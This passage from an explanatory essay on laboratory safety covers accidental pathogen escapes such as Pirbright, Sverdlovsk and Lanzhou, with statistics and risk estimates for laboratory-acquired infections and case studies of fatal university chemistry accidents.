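Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people but spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs. On August 3, 2007, British officials confirmed it on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from Pirbright. At Pirbright, the Institute for Animal Health researched the virus, largely for the government, and Merial, a private company, used it to make vaccine. The disease reached eight farms, and the authorities culled thousands of animals.

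The strain was not believed to be circulating in nature, and both organisations had been using it. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, found no fault in the air filters or other main safety features of either building. The weak point was the drains, old pipes that carried each organisation's disinfected liquid waste to a shared treatment plant meant to kill any remaining virus.

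This arrangement worked for the institute, which used small amounts of virus. Merial had been growing 12,000 litres, and its disinfection probably left some of the virus alive. The pipes were therefore part of the containment, and they very likely leaked. Spratt's best guess was that virus reached the soil and that contractors' vehicles carried it to the first farm. He stressed that this was unproven. Genetic sequencing could not show whether the virus came from the institute or Merial.

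People had known for years that the pipes needed replacing. The institute, Merial and the responsible ministry, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), had discussed it at length, but nobody had provided the money. Merial's site director accepted that live virus was probably entering the drains, but the institute's biosafety officer did not seem to know this. Defra licensed and inspected the site and also paid for about 65 percent of the institute's work there. A later review, quoted in the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*, concluded that Defra could not act as an independent regulator.

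The site leaked again that November. The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* reported that Iain Anderson, who reviewed the outbreak for the government, saw the leak as evidence that the organisations were still not communicating properly.

### Two factories: Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou

Merial's part in the Pirbright escape suggests that pathogens can escape from production plants as easily as from research laboratories. Two other escapes came from plants repeating a known process.

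On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores drifted out of a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Nearly all had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the facility. Livestock died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of April 2 but rarely did so during the rest of the month. The team estimated that the facility had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

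Meselson and colleagues could not establish what had gone wrong inside the plant. The usual explanation comes from Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* quotes his description of a plant that dried and ground anthrax around the clock in three shifts. A technician removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note that it needed replacing. By Alibek's account, the next shift started the machines without one. He was not there, and the date he gives, March 30, does not fit the wind evidence. Still, a missing filter would explain an invisible release from a plant that otherwise seemed to be running normally.

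The Soviet military told nobody what had happened, not even the local health authorities, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and later offered vaccination in the district, but the authorities also spent effort burning uninspected meat at highway checkpoints, and police shot stray dogs. People were still falling ill in mid-May. An early warning would have left time to give antibiotics to everyone downwind and would probably have saved lives.

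In July and August 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, in north-western China, used expired disinfectant while making a vaccine against brucellosis, a livestock disease that gives people fever and joint pain and can become chronic. As a result, the factory's exhaust gas still carried live bacteria. The wind blew them towards a veterinary research institute, where students and staff began testing positive in November. The city's health commission counted 3,245 infections by September 2020, and later testing raised the total above 10,000. The commission reported no deaths.

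The outbreaks in Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou began with lapses in routine factory work. Workers failed to replace a filter in Sverdlovsk and used an old batch of disinfectant in Lanzhou. A factory manager can prevent most lapses like these by making sure that staff follow the existing procedure, but in a research laboratory that procedure may be out of date. Scientists in Birmingham took on more virus, and those in Singapore took on a new one, without improving their precautions to match. The Beijing laboratory relied on an inactivation method that nobody had properly checked.

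### Two disputed origins

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world after appearing in China and the Soviet Union. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, although flu viruses normally change from year to year. Many virologists therefore think it came from a frozen sample, through either a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine. Chinese virologists rejected a laboratory source in 1978, saying the laboratories concerned had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. No official review has settled the question.

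The origin of Covid-19 is more bitterly contested. Those who favour a natural origin cite the cluster of early cases around a market in Wuhan, and genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible wild animals in the same stalls. Those who suspect a laboratory leak point out that Wuhan was a centre of research on bat coronaviruses, that nobody has found an infected animal from the market and that China has withheld records. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not provided. By then the CIA, the FBI and the US Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin, while other American intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural one. Most of these agencies had low confidence in their judgements.

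### What the escapes have in common

| Escape | Known harm | From release to detection | From detection to an official finding on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 deaths | 9 days | 13 years |
| Birmingham, 1978 | 2 infected, 1 death | About a month | 4 months, published after 23 |
| Singapore, 2003 | 1 infected | 16 days | 15 days |
| Taipei, 2003 | 1 infected | 11 days | Almost immediate |
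| Beijing, 2004 | 9 infected, 1 death | At least 4 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Pirbright, 2007 | 8 farms infected | A few weeks at most | 4 days |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | Over 10,000 infected | About 4 months | About a month |

Old infrastructure probably contributed to the escape at Pirbright, and also to the one in Birmingham if the virus travelled through the duct. In both places, scientists and inspectors paid much less attention to the ducts and drains leading out of the laboratory than to the cabinets and air filters. New buildings would not have prevented the SARS infections.

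Divided responsibility did more damage. In Birmingham, the WHO knew that the laboratory fell short of its standards, the advisory group could influence the ministry that approved the work, and the university employed the staff. None of them had all the information, and each had some reason to think that another had checked. At Pirbright, all the parties knew the pipes needed repair, but none was clearly responsible for paying for it.

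Disclosure was quickest where the investigators were independent of the organisation under suspicion. Chi reported in *UK virus outbreak likely due to Surrey labs* that the Health and Safety Executive pointed to the Pirbright site within four days of the first confirmed case. In Sverdlovsk, the KGB confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson and colleagues had to reconstruct the outbreak from interviews with families, pathologists' private notes and the dates on gravestones. Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in 1992 that the KGB had admitted a military cause.

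## How often do laboratory workers get infected and pathogens escape?

Nobody knows how often laboratory workers catch the pathogens they handle, or how often those pathogens escape. Researchers have counted the known cases several times since the 1940s, and the United States and Canada require laboratories to report some kinds of accident. These counts and reports suggest that minor accidents are common but rarely make anyone ill. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many cases went unrecorded and how much laboratory work people did, and good figures for either are scarce.

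### Counting the known infections

The first large counts came from surveys. In 1949 two American researchers, Sulkin and Pike, reported 222 laboratory-acquired infections and 21 deaths in the United States. They then surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and by 1951 had found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Pike continued the count, which had reached 3,921 infections by 1976, more than half of them from research laboratories, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. Some of the early infections came from habits that laboratories have since abandoned. In an even older study of typhoid, 16 of the 23 infections with a known cause came from sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth.

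Q fever, a bacterial disease of livestock that can cause pneumonia in people, shows how high the risk once was. In 1940, 15 of the 153 people working in one NIH building caught it within 54 days. *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research* lists 104 Q fever infections in American laboratories before 1951 and 80 more between 1950 and 1963. A catalogue covering 2001 to 2021 lists none. Worse reporting alone could hardly explain such a drop, though fewer people may work with the bacterium now.

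Modern reviewers have mostly searched publications instead of surveying laboratories. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, news reports and biosafety databases and found 309 infections in 94 reports, with eight deaths. One common type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, and a single outbreak among students and laboratory employees across 38 American states accounted for 109 cases.

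Four-fifths of the infections involved pathogens in risk group 2, which laboratories usually handle at BSL-2. Only three involved pathogens in risk group 4, the most dangerous group. Most of the known infections therefore happen in ordinary teaching, hospital and research laboratories. These laboratories also employ far more people than high-containment laboratories, and Blacksell and colleagues suggest that staff may take less care with pathogens they consider mild.

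The same review counted 16 escapes separately. Its broad definition of an escape included the smallpox vials in the Maryland cold room and the anthrax extracts that CDC staff carried between rooms. The review classified the pathogen as having stayed inside the laboratory in four of the 16 cases. Most of the escapes caused no known human infections, but the one from the Lanzhou vaccine factory infected 10,528 people. That is 34 times the review's total of 309 laboratory-acquired infections, which excludes the Lanzhou victims. Because one event can infect more people than two decades of others combined, the average number of victims per year is a poor predictor of the next year's number.

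A later, larger count by several of the same researchers, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024. Research laboratories had 276 of these infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, had 227 infections and five deaths. The other 209 infections probably include cases with no clear location, which made up a quarter of the infections in the earlier review, and cases from places such as vaccine plants.

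The higher total is much more likely to come from a wider search than from a rise in infections. The second review drew on 2.7 times as many reports as the first and found 2.3 times as many infections. The two reviews cover mostly the same years, so for new infections to account for the whole difference, laboratories would have had to go from about 14 known infections a year to more than 120 after the first review ended.

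Even the widest literature searches miss many infections. In *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues analysed 1,126 incidents from 125 years. Pike alone had counted more than three times as many infections by 1976, although the figures are not strictly comparable because one incident can involve several people. Literature searches, unlike surveys, cannot find infections that nobody published, so the low modern totals do not prove that laboratories have become safer. Blacksell and colleagues think that infections have probably become less frequent, but warn that their cases could be "the tip of the iceberg".

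### What laboratories have to report

Compulsory reporting should give a more complete count, though the American system covers only select agents. Any American laboratory must report the release of one, even if it never registered to hold it. Releases include escapes and any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needle prick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, and 231 of them involved exposed workers. Laboratories gave 945 people health services such as check-ups, monitoring or antibiotics, and nobody fell ill. In 2023 the program received 215 reports, and one exposure led to illness.

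Unregistered laboratories, typically in hospitals, submitted 190 of the 273 reports in 2024 and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received health services. Their staff often start work on a patient's sample at an open bench and learn only later that it contains a select agent. At registered institutions, 69 people received health services out of 8,902 with approved access to select agents, or about one in 130.

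Nobody can work out the same figure for hospitals, because nobody knows how many technicians open samples that might contain a select agent. The closest evidence concerns one bacterium, *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, which causes melioidosis, a serious tropical disease. *Occupational Laboratory Exposures to Burkholderia pseudomallei in the United States* traced 81 occasions between 2008 and 2014 when a laboratory received a sample that turned out to contain the bacterium. On 48 of them, the laboratory exposed at least one worker. *Biosafety and biosecurity for Burkholderia pseudomallei and Burkholderia mallei* reports that American laboratories exposed 855 people to *B. pseudomallei* between 2008 and 2024. None developed melioidosis, but five had a fourfold rise in antibodies, which can be a sign of infection without symptoms.

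The Federal Select Agent Program also reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since the programme began in 2003. This does not include deaths from strains that the select agent rules do not cover. In 2009 an American researcher who had been working with one such strain, a weakened form of plague bacteria, died of plague caught in a laboratory. Doctors gave preventive antibiotics to more than 90 other people.

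In Canada, every facility that works with human pathogens in risk group 2 or above needs a licence and must report exposures to the Public Health Agency of Canada. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents that year. Human factors, such as a slip or a skipped step, contributed to 62 percent of them. Problems with written procedures contributed to 38 percent, including cases in which staff followed instructions that were wrong for the task.

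| | United States, 2024 | Canada, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens covered | Select agents only | Risk group 2 and above |
| Who must report | Any laboratory | Licensed facilities |
| Incidents that exposed workers | 231 | 71 |
| People | 945 given health services | 132 exposed |
| Infections | No illnesses | 1 confirmed, 2 suspected |
| Size of the group reporting | 230 registered institutions, plus an unknown number of others | 1,052 licences |

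### How much goes unrecorded

Canada's compulsory reporting system allows a rough check on how many laboratory-acquired infections reach the published record. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada in a search covering almost 22 years of publications. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) used the compulsory reports and found nine incidents that had led to infection in six years. Per year, the publications captured about a tenth of what the reporting system did. The numbers are small, so the true share could easily be twice or half that, and it may differ in other countries.

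Many countries have even fewer published reports of infections. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018) found only 27 published reports for the whole region between 1982 and 2016. By contrast, in a survey of clinical laboratory directors in an American online network, about a third reported at least one infection from 2002 to 2004, according to *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*.

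Even compulsory reporting captures only what people notice. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, studied all 1,058 people in the Canadian reports from 2016 to 2024. They classed 36 as infected, including suspected cases and people whose blood tests showed signs of infection. How the pathogen had reached them was unknown for 11 of the 36, compared with one in ten of the uninfected. The infected people were also about half as likely to have consulted an occupational health service in the first week. Some had probably noticed no accident and realised that something had gone wrong only when they fell ill.

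Routine staff testing could find such infections, but it is not standard practice even at BSL-4 laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to researchers at these laboratories, managers may consider testing unnecessary or worry about its cost and false alarms. The team simulated a worker infected with a virus resembling the original strain of Covid-19. Without routine testing, 42 percent of the simulations led to an outbreak of at least 50 people. Weekly testing cut this to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how accurate the test was and how quickly infected workers isolated themselves. Routine testing would also show how many infections current reporting systems miss.

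### Why a laboratory with more reports may be safer

Reports of accidents can rise because laboratories have become more dangerous or because they report more honestly. The American figures seem to reflect more honest reporting. The federal departments of health and agriculture (HHS and USDA) received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 20 a year. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) gives a total of 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Most of these must have come after 2006, at a rate of almost 140 a year, and by 2024 the annual figure had doubled. Infections did not rise with the reports. Laboratories reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, compared with one illness in 2023 and none in 2024.

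Canada's reported rate has also risen, from 38 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences in 2022 to 61.5 in 2023 and 67.5 in 2024. The 2024 rate was not significantly different from the 2016 to 2023 average of 55.5. The return to normal work after the pandemic may explain part of the increase, and so may better reporting. The health agency had been teaching laboratories how and when to report, and the typical delay before a report fell to five days, the shortest since 2020.

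Differences between laboratories are just as hard to interpret. In the *Burkholderia* study, four laboratories accounted for a third of the exposure events. They may have been careless, received more of the dangerous samples, or been more willing to report mistakes.

Comparing harmless reports with harmful ones is one way to tell these explanations apart. In the Canadian reports, 6.7 percent of the people who worked at universities became infected, compared with 1.8 percent of those who worked in hospitals. University exposures may be more dangerous, since more of them involve animals and inexperienced students. But hospitals may also report many trivial exposures that university researchers would not. Universities and hospitals reported incidents at almost the same average rate per licence between 2016 and 2023, so if university researchers leave more incidents out, their true rate is higher.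 A regulator that punished laboratories for high counts would encourage underreporting, and in 2014 CDC staff already feared the consequences of reporting incidents.

Dividing by the number of licences does not make the comparison fair either, because one licence may cover a handful of people and another a large workforce, and the Canadian system does not record how many people work at each facility. A proper rate would divide by the number of people exposed to the hazard or, better still, by the hours they spent on risky procedures. Even the number of high-containment laboratories is uncertain. There were 51 BSL-4 laboratories operating in 2023, but nobody has a reliable worldwide count of BSL-3 laboratories. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008, and Merler and colleagues put the world total at several thousand.

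### How small risks add up

Escapes are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency at a single laboratory, so researchers estimate a probability for each laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory operating for one year. Call this probability p. The chance that a laboratory gets through a year without an escape is 1 − p. If N laboratories operate for T years and their risks are independent, the chance that none of them has an escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N × T times. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

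1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, estimated the chance of an escape from experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They assumed that each laboratory has a 0.2 percent chance of an escape per year and that ten laboratories would do such work for ten years, which makes 100 laboratory-years. The chance of no escape in that time is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 18 percent.

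That estimate of p comes from known cases. If laboratories report only a tenth of such events, the real value is 2 percent, and the answers change as follows:

| Laboratory-years | Chance of at least one escape if p is 0.2% | Chance if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 18% | 87% |
| 500 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Correcting for under-reporting raises the annual risk at a single laboratory from very small to small. Across ten laboratories over a decade, the same correction makes an otherwise unlikely event one that planners should expect. Under-reporting therefore matters more for a government deciding whether to fund a whole field of research than for a scientist deciding whether to work in a particular building.

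The formula is only approximate, because laboratories differ in risk and their escapes are not entirely independent. Laboratories borrow procedures from each other, as the CDC's anthrax team did, so one bad method can cause failures in several places. Shared faults therefore tend to cluster escapes. For the same average number of escapes, clustering makes the chance of at least one lower than the formula gives, and the chance of several higher.

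A laboratory can go decades without an escape and still have a substantial annual risk of one. If that risk is p, the chance of seeing no escapes in n laboratory-years is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject values of p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time, which gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. A laboratory that has operated for 30 years without an escape has therefore shown only that its annual risk is probably below 10 percent. Showing that the risk is below 0.2 percent would take 1,500 laboratory-years without an escape, which the world's 51 BSL-4 laboratories would need about 29 years to accumulate.

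The select agent programme has a longer record. Its registered institutions have operated for more than 5,000 institution-years since 2003 with no reported illness among the general public, which gives an upper limit of about 0.06 percent on the yearly chance that an institution causes one. But this assumes that someone would have traced any such illness back to the laboratory. If there were only a one in ten chance of tracing it, the limit would rise to 0.6 percent.

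### The disputed estimates

Klotz and Sylvester derived their estimate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year from CDC data on select agent laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Of the 11 infections in that period, four at BSL-3 laboratories initially went undetected or unreported. They counted these four as escapes because the infected people had presumably gone home. They then divided four by 2,044 laboratory-years, based on an average of 292 registered laboratories over seven years.

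They considered the result too low because all four infections came from BSL-3 laboratories, while the 292 also included BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories. The CDC had not given them a separate count for BSL-3. But the result may also be too high, because the programme registers institutions, which can each have several laboratories, so the actual number of laboratories may be much larger than 292. With only four infections, chance alone also leaves the rate uncertain, within a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.5 percent.

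A more basic objection is that none of the 11 infections counted as escapes spread to another person. Containment has seriously failed when an infected worker goes home, but whether anyone else falls ill depends heavily on the pathogen. An average across all select agents may also misstate the risk at flu laboratories, which use extra precautions for their most dangerous strains. Klotz later re-estimated the annual risk from releases reported between 2003 and 2017. Cohen and colleagues give his result as 0.3 percent per laboratory, and as 15.8 percent over five years for the 14 laboratories then doing this kind of flu research combined. The second figure implies an annual risk closer to 0.25 percent per laboratory.

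Official estimates of the risk of escape have varied widely. Before the US government built a laboratory for animal diseases in Manhattan, Kansas, the Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and infect animals. Its first assessment implied a probability of about 70 percent over the building's 50-year life, or 2.4 percent a year. A National Research Council committee thought the risk could well be higher. The department then revised its estimate to 0.11 percent over the same 50 years, about a thousand times lower per year. The committee rejected the new figure too, finding that it rested on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

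Klotz and Sylvester used the 2.4 percent as their worst case for flu research, which raised the chance of an escape from ten laboratories in ten years to 91 percent. This step in their argument is weak because a virus escapes from a building that houses infected cattle by different routes than from a laboratory that works with ferrets and cell cultures, and because foot-and-mouth virus spreads exceptionally easily among livestock.

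They then multiplied the chance of an escape by the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic, which they put at 1 to 30 percent. In the worst case, this gave a 27 percent chance of a pandemic within ten years, and they called for a ban on the research. With their basic estimate of 0.2 percent, the same calculation gives 0.2 to 5 percent.

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, studied the same kind of research and estimated the annual probability that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* used these figures in its calculations. Over ten years, the probability is between 0.02 and 1 percent. Gryphon's upper estimates therefore overlap with Klotz and Sylvester's lower ones, although the two studies cover different laboratories. Klotz and Sylvester's worst case is far above Gryphon's range,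 mainly because they took the escape rate from the Kansas assessment.

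## How have researchers been killed and maimed in university laboratories?

Accidents in university chemistry laboratories usually hurt the people at the bench, many of them students or recent graduates, whereas pathogens that escape from a biology laboratory endanger people outside it. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, found no regulator, university or professional body that had worked out how many laboratory accidents happen at universities each year. They cite a federal count of 120 accidents in American university research laboratories since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths, but this includes only accidents severe enough that universities had to report them. In the surveys they reviewed, between 25 and 38 percent of laboratory workers had been involved in an accident or injury that their supervisor never heard about.

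Investigators have closely examined a few of the worst accidents and found out what the researchers were doing, who had taught them to do it, and what had already gone wrong.

### A syringe at UCLA, 2008

On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji was making vinyllithium, a starting material for her group's research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She was 23 and had finished her chemistry degree that May. In *Investigation Report*, Baudendistel (2009) reconstructed the accident for California's workplace safety agency from interviews, records and Sangji's laboratory notebook.

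The reaction required tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire when it touches air. Chemists have to move it from the bottle to the flask without letting air in. They can draw small amounts through a rubber seal with a syringe, but for larger amounts they prefer a tube with a needle at each end, which connects the two containers.

Sangji needed about 160 millilitres for a reaction three times as large as the one she had run in October. She planned to move it in three batches of about 53 millilitres, using a 60-millilitre plastic syringe. The usual rule is to choose a syringe that holds twice the volume being transferred, because a plunger drawn almost to the end of the barrel becomes unstable. The supplier also recommended clamping the bottle, using a needle one to two feet long and letting nitrogen pressure push the plunger back. Sangji's needle was about two inches long and could not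 reach the liquid in an upright bottle. She had to tip the bottle or lay it on its side, and pull the plunger by hand.

The plunger came out of the syringe barrel, and the liquid spilled over Sangji's hands and torso and ignited. She was wearing a synthetic sweatshirt and no lab coat, and she ran away from the emergency shower. A colleague wrapped his own coat around her, but it began to burn too, so he poured water over her from a sink. She had burns over 43 percent of her body and died 18 days later.

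Nobody could say clearly who had taught Sangji to handle tert-butyllithium. The principal investigator, Patrick Harran, had watched her transfer a less dangerous chemical on her first day and assumed that a senior postdoc would show her the rest. Sangji emailed the postdoc to ask for his procedure and first ran the reaction on October 17, four days after starting the job. The postdoc thought he had probably helped her but could not remember what he had told her, and he had left the group by December.

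His own technique was poor. He told the investigator that he would use a 50- or 60-millilitre syringe to move 50 millilitres, that he pulled harder when a plunger stuck, and that he had pulled plungers all the way out a few times, though probably never with a liquid that ignites in air. The supplier packed instructions with the bottles, but he always put them aside and may never have read them. Sangji made several of the same mistakes. Harran described handling methods like these as "lore" that chemists pass from one generation to the next. Beginners who learn this way also pick up unsafe habits that have not yet hurt their teachers. The National Research Council warned that students may not realise that a process they have used without incident is dangerous.

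The published literature would not have helped Sangji much either. Ménard and Trant describe a search of chemistry journals for 11 hazardous compounds, including tert-butyllithium. The compounds appeared 107 times, but only one article included a warning.

Sangji had worked under much closer supervision at her previous job, with a small chemical company. She watched each new procedure, then repeated it with her supervisor present, and the company never let her work without a more experienced chemist in the laboratory. It also issued her five lab coats. UCLA gave her no general safety training. New graduate students got a two-hour session, but Harran believed that his assistant had been told it was not available to staff in Sangji's category. Baudendistel found no record that anyone at UCLA had issued Sangji a lab coat.

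On October 30, two months before the fire, an inspector from UCLA's safety office visited Harran's laboratories, saw three people, none wearing a lab coat, and wrote that researchers must wear coats when handling hazardous materials. Sangji was at work that day. Principal investigators usually had 30 days to correct problems, but Harran asked to wait until his group moved to its permanent laboratories on another floor, and the inspector agreed.

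The student who accompanied the inspector remembered hearing that coats were optional, while the inspector remembered saying that people had to wear them but conceded that the university's written policy was only a recommendation. Harran said he encouraged his group to wear coats and had always seen Sangji in one, but several researchers told the investigator that most of the group did not wear them regularly.

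Other UCLA students had been injured before Sangji. In November 2007, a graduate student knocked over a bottle of alcohol near a Bunsen burner, caught fire and spent a week in hospital. On December 22, 2008, a week before Sangji's accident, another student's reaction exploded, burning and cutting his face. Neither student was wearing a lab coat. When the state's investigator came to interview the first student in September 2009, nine months after Sangji's accident, the student was working at his bench without a lab coat.

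A lab coat might not have saved Sangji. Her colleague's coat burned, and a chemist at the supplier told the investigator that this work required at least a fire-resistant coat. Baudendistel concluded that an ordinary cotton coat would have been wholly insufficient, although Harran thought it adequate. The inspector had therefore noticed a sign of poor safety habits but missed the hazard that killed her. EHS staff did not normally review the procedures for individual experiments, so they had no way of knowing that an inexperienced chemist would be handling so much tert-butyllithium.

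This was also a criminal investigation, and it ended with a recommendation to charge Harran and the university with involuntary manslaughter, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012). The case later ended without a conviction. The investigation's conclusions about blame therefore warrant some care. But much of the evidence about how the laboratory worked came from members of the group and the university's own safety staff, who agreed on most of it.

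### Ten grams of explosive at Texas Tech, 2010

On January 7, 2010, an explosion at Texas Tech University injured Preston Brown, a fifth-year graduate student. The compound that exploded was most likely nickel hydrazine perchlorate (Kemsley, 2010, *Texas Tech Lessons*). Brown was making new explosive compounds and measuring their properties for a federal programme to improve the detection of explosives. He had joined the project about a year earlier with no experience of explosives, and he prepared by reading published papers.

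The two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, they told some students in person and expected senior students to tell newer ones. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

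Brown and a first-year student he was mentoring wanted to make more because they needed to run several tests on the compound. In one, researchers drop a weight on a sample from different heights to see how easily it explodes, and each drop uses 15 to 20 milligrams. They also worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make a single batch of about ten grams, 100 times the limit. They did not ask the PIs, and no written rule required them to.

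The students had noticed that small samples did not explode on impact when wet with water or a solvent called hexane. They assumed the same would be true of a larger amount, but nobody had checked. The product had formed clumps, so Brown put about half of it in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back and stirred the powder once more without putting them back on. The powder detonated, and Brown lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye.

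According to US Navy guidelines, 500 milligrams of explosive is enough to injure someone, but not permanently. The mortar held roughly ten times as much.

The same research groups had two near misses about three years earlier. In one, a student's reaction began giving off nitrogen with loud bangs, and she ran away. People concluded that students should stay nearby so they could inform the emergency services. Nobody seems to have asked why she had started the experiment without a plan for what might go wrong.

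The other near miss closely resembled the accident. A student mixed up the units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The PI discovered this at a group meeting by asking how much there was, and immediately divided it into smaller, safer quantities. Brown, then a member of the laboratory, saw this happen. But nobody reported the near miss outside the research groups or wrote down a limit afterwards. Without a written limit, a student could easily have concluded that 30 grams was too much without realising that 10 grams was also too much.

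Texas Tech had modelled its chemical safety plan on a federal standard concerned mainly with poisonous chemicals, so the plan required written procedures for substances that cause cancer or birth defects but not for explosives. Most chemistry graduate students had skipped the university's optional general safety course, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the course would probably not have prevented the accident, because it did not cover the hazards of particular research projects.

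### A gas tank in Hawaii, 2016

Thea Ekins-Coward was a 29-year-old postdoc in a University of Hawaii laboratory that fed bacteria a mixture of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. On March 16, 2016, she was working alone when the tank that held the mixture exploded. She lost an arm, suffered burns to her face and temporarily lost some of her hearing.

Hydrogen burns violently in oxygen, so with both gases in one tank, a single spark inside could set off the whole contents at once. AIChE (2016), the American professional body for chemical engineers, reported that the tank held 50 litres at about 6 bar, roughly half the 11.6 bar that it could safely contain. The manufacturer had intended the tank only for dry compressed air, which does not explode. When hydrogen burns in a closed tank of oxygen, the pressure rises several times over in a fraction of a second, enough to exceed that limit.

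Investigators disagreed about what caused the spark. The Honolulu Fire Department concluded in April that an unsuitable pressure gauge on the tank had produced it. The university then hired the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, which reached a different conclusion in July, as Science (2016) reported. According to Kemsley, the center had an outside laboratory rebuild the equipment and test the possible causes. UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)* reports that the most likely cause was static electricity that discharged through the gauge into the tank.

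Static charge builds up on a person or a metal object that has no electrical connection to the ground. It jumps as a spark when the person touches something at a different voltage, such as a door handle after walking across a carpet. A spark too weak to feel can ignite hydrogen. Engineers usually prevent such sparks by wiring metal equipment to the ground so that the charge drains away, but nobody had grounded the tank or its instruments.

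The disagreement affects what other laboratories should do. If the fire department was right, a gauge designed for flammable gases might have prevented the explosion, but if static was the cause, a laboratory with such a gauge would still need to ground its equipment. In either case, the underlying danger was the explosive mixture in the tank, and the surest way to prevent the explosion would have been to keep the hydrogen and oxygen apart until they reached the bacteria.

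Several warnings preceded the accident. People in the laboratory had already seen static sparks from ungrounded metal equipment, according to AIChE. Campus Alert Archive, an online collection of university incidents and a weaker source, reports that Ekins-Coward told her PI in February about a shock from the tank. Shortly before the accident, there was also a minor explosion inside a smaller tank with a similar mixture, but nobody was hurt.

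The project had run since 2008 without an accident, and the laboratory had passed a safety inspection that January, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Just a Spark?*, but neither was strong evidence that the work was safe. By the usual statistical test, eight years without an accident are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 30 percent. And the state's workplace safety agency later listed 15 violations in connection with the explosion, according to Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast*.

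### Mercury through a glove at Dartmouth, 1996

The Chemical Safety Board's video about the Texas Tech explosion also covers two deaths, one at UCLA and one at Dartmouth College, according to Texas Tech University's *The U.S. CSB Investigation*. The Dartmouth victim, unlike those in the other cases, was an expert who was being careful.

Karen Wetterhahn was a chemistry professor who studied how toxic metals damage cells. On August 14, 1996, she was preparing a sample of dimethylmercury, a liquid that chemists used as a reference for measuring other mercury compounds. She worked in a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet that draws vapour away from the user, and wore latex gloves. One or more drops fell on a glove. She finished the job, took off the gloves and washed her hands.

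Wetterhahn felt well for months, but in January 1997 she began to have trouble with her balance and speech. Doctors found about 4,000 micrograms of mercury per litre of her blood, 20 times the level they regard as toxic. Treatment removed some of the mercury but could not repair the damage to her brain. She fell into a coma within weeks and died on June 8, aged 48.

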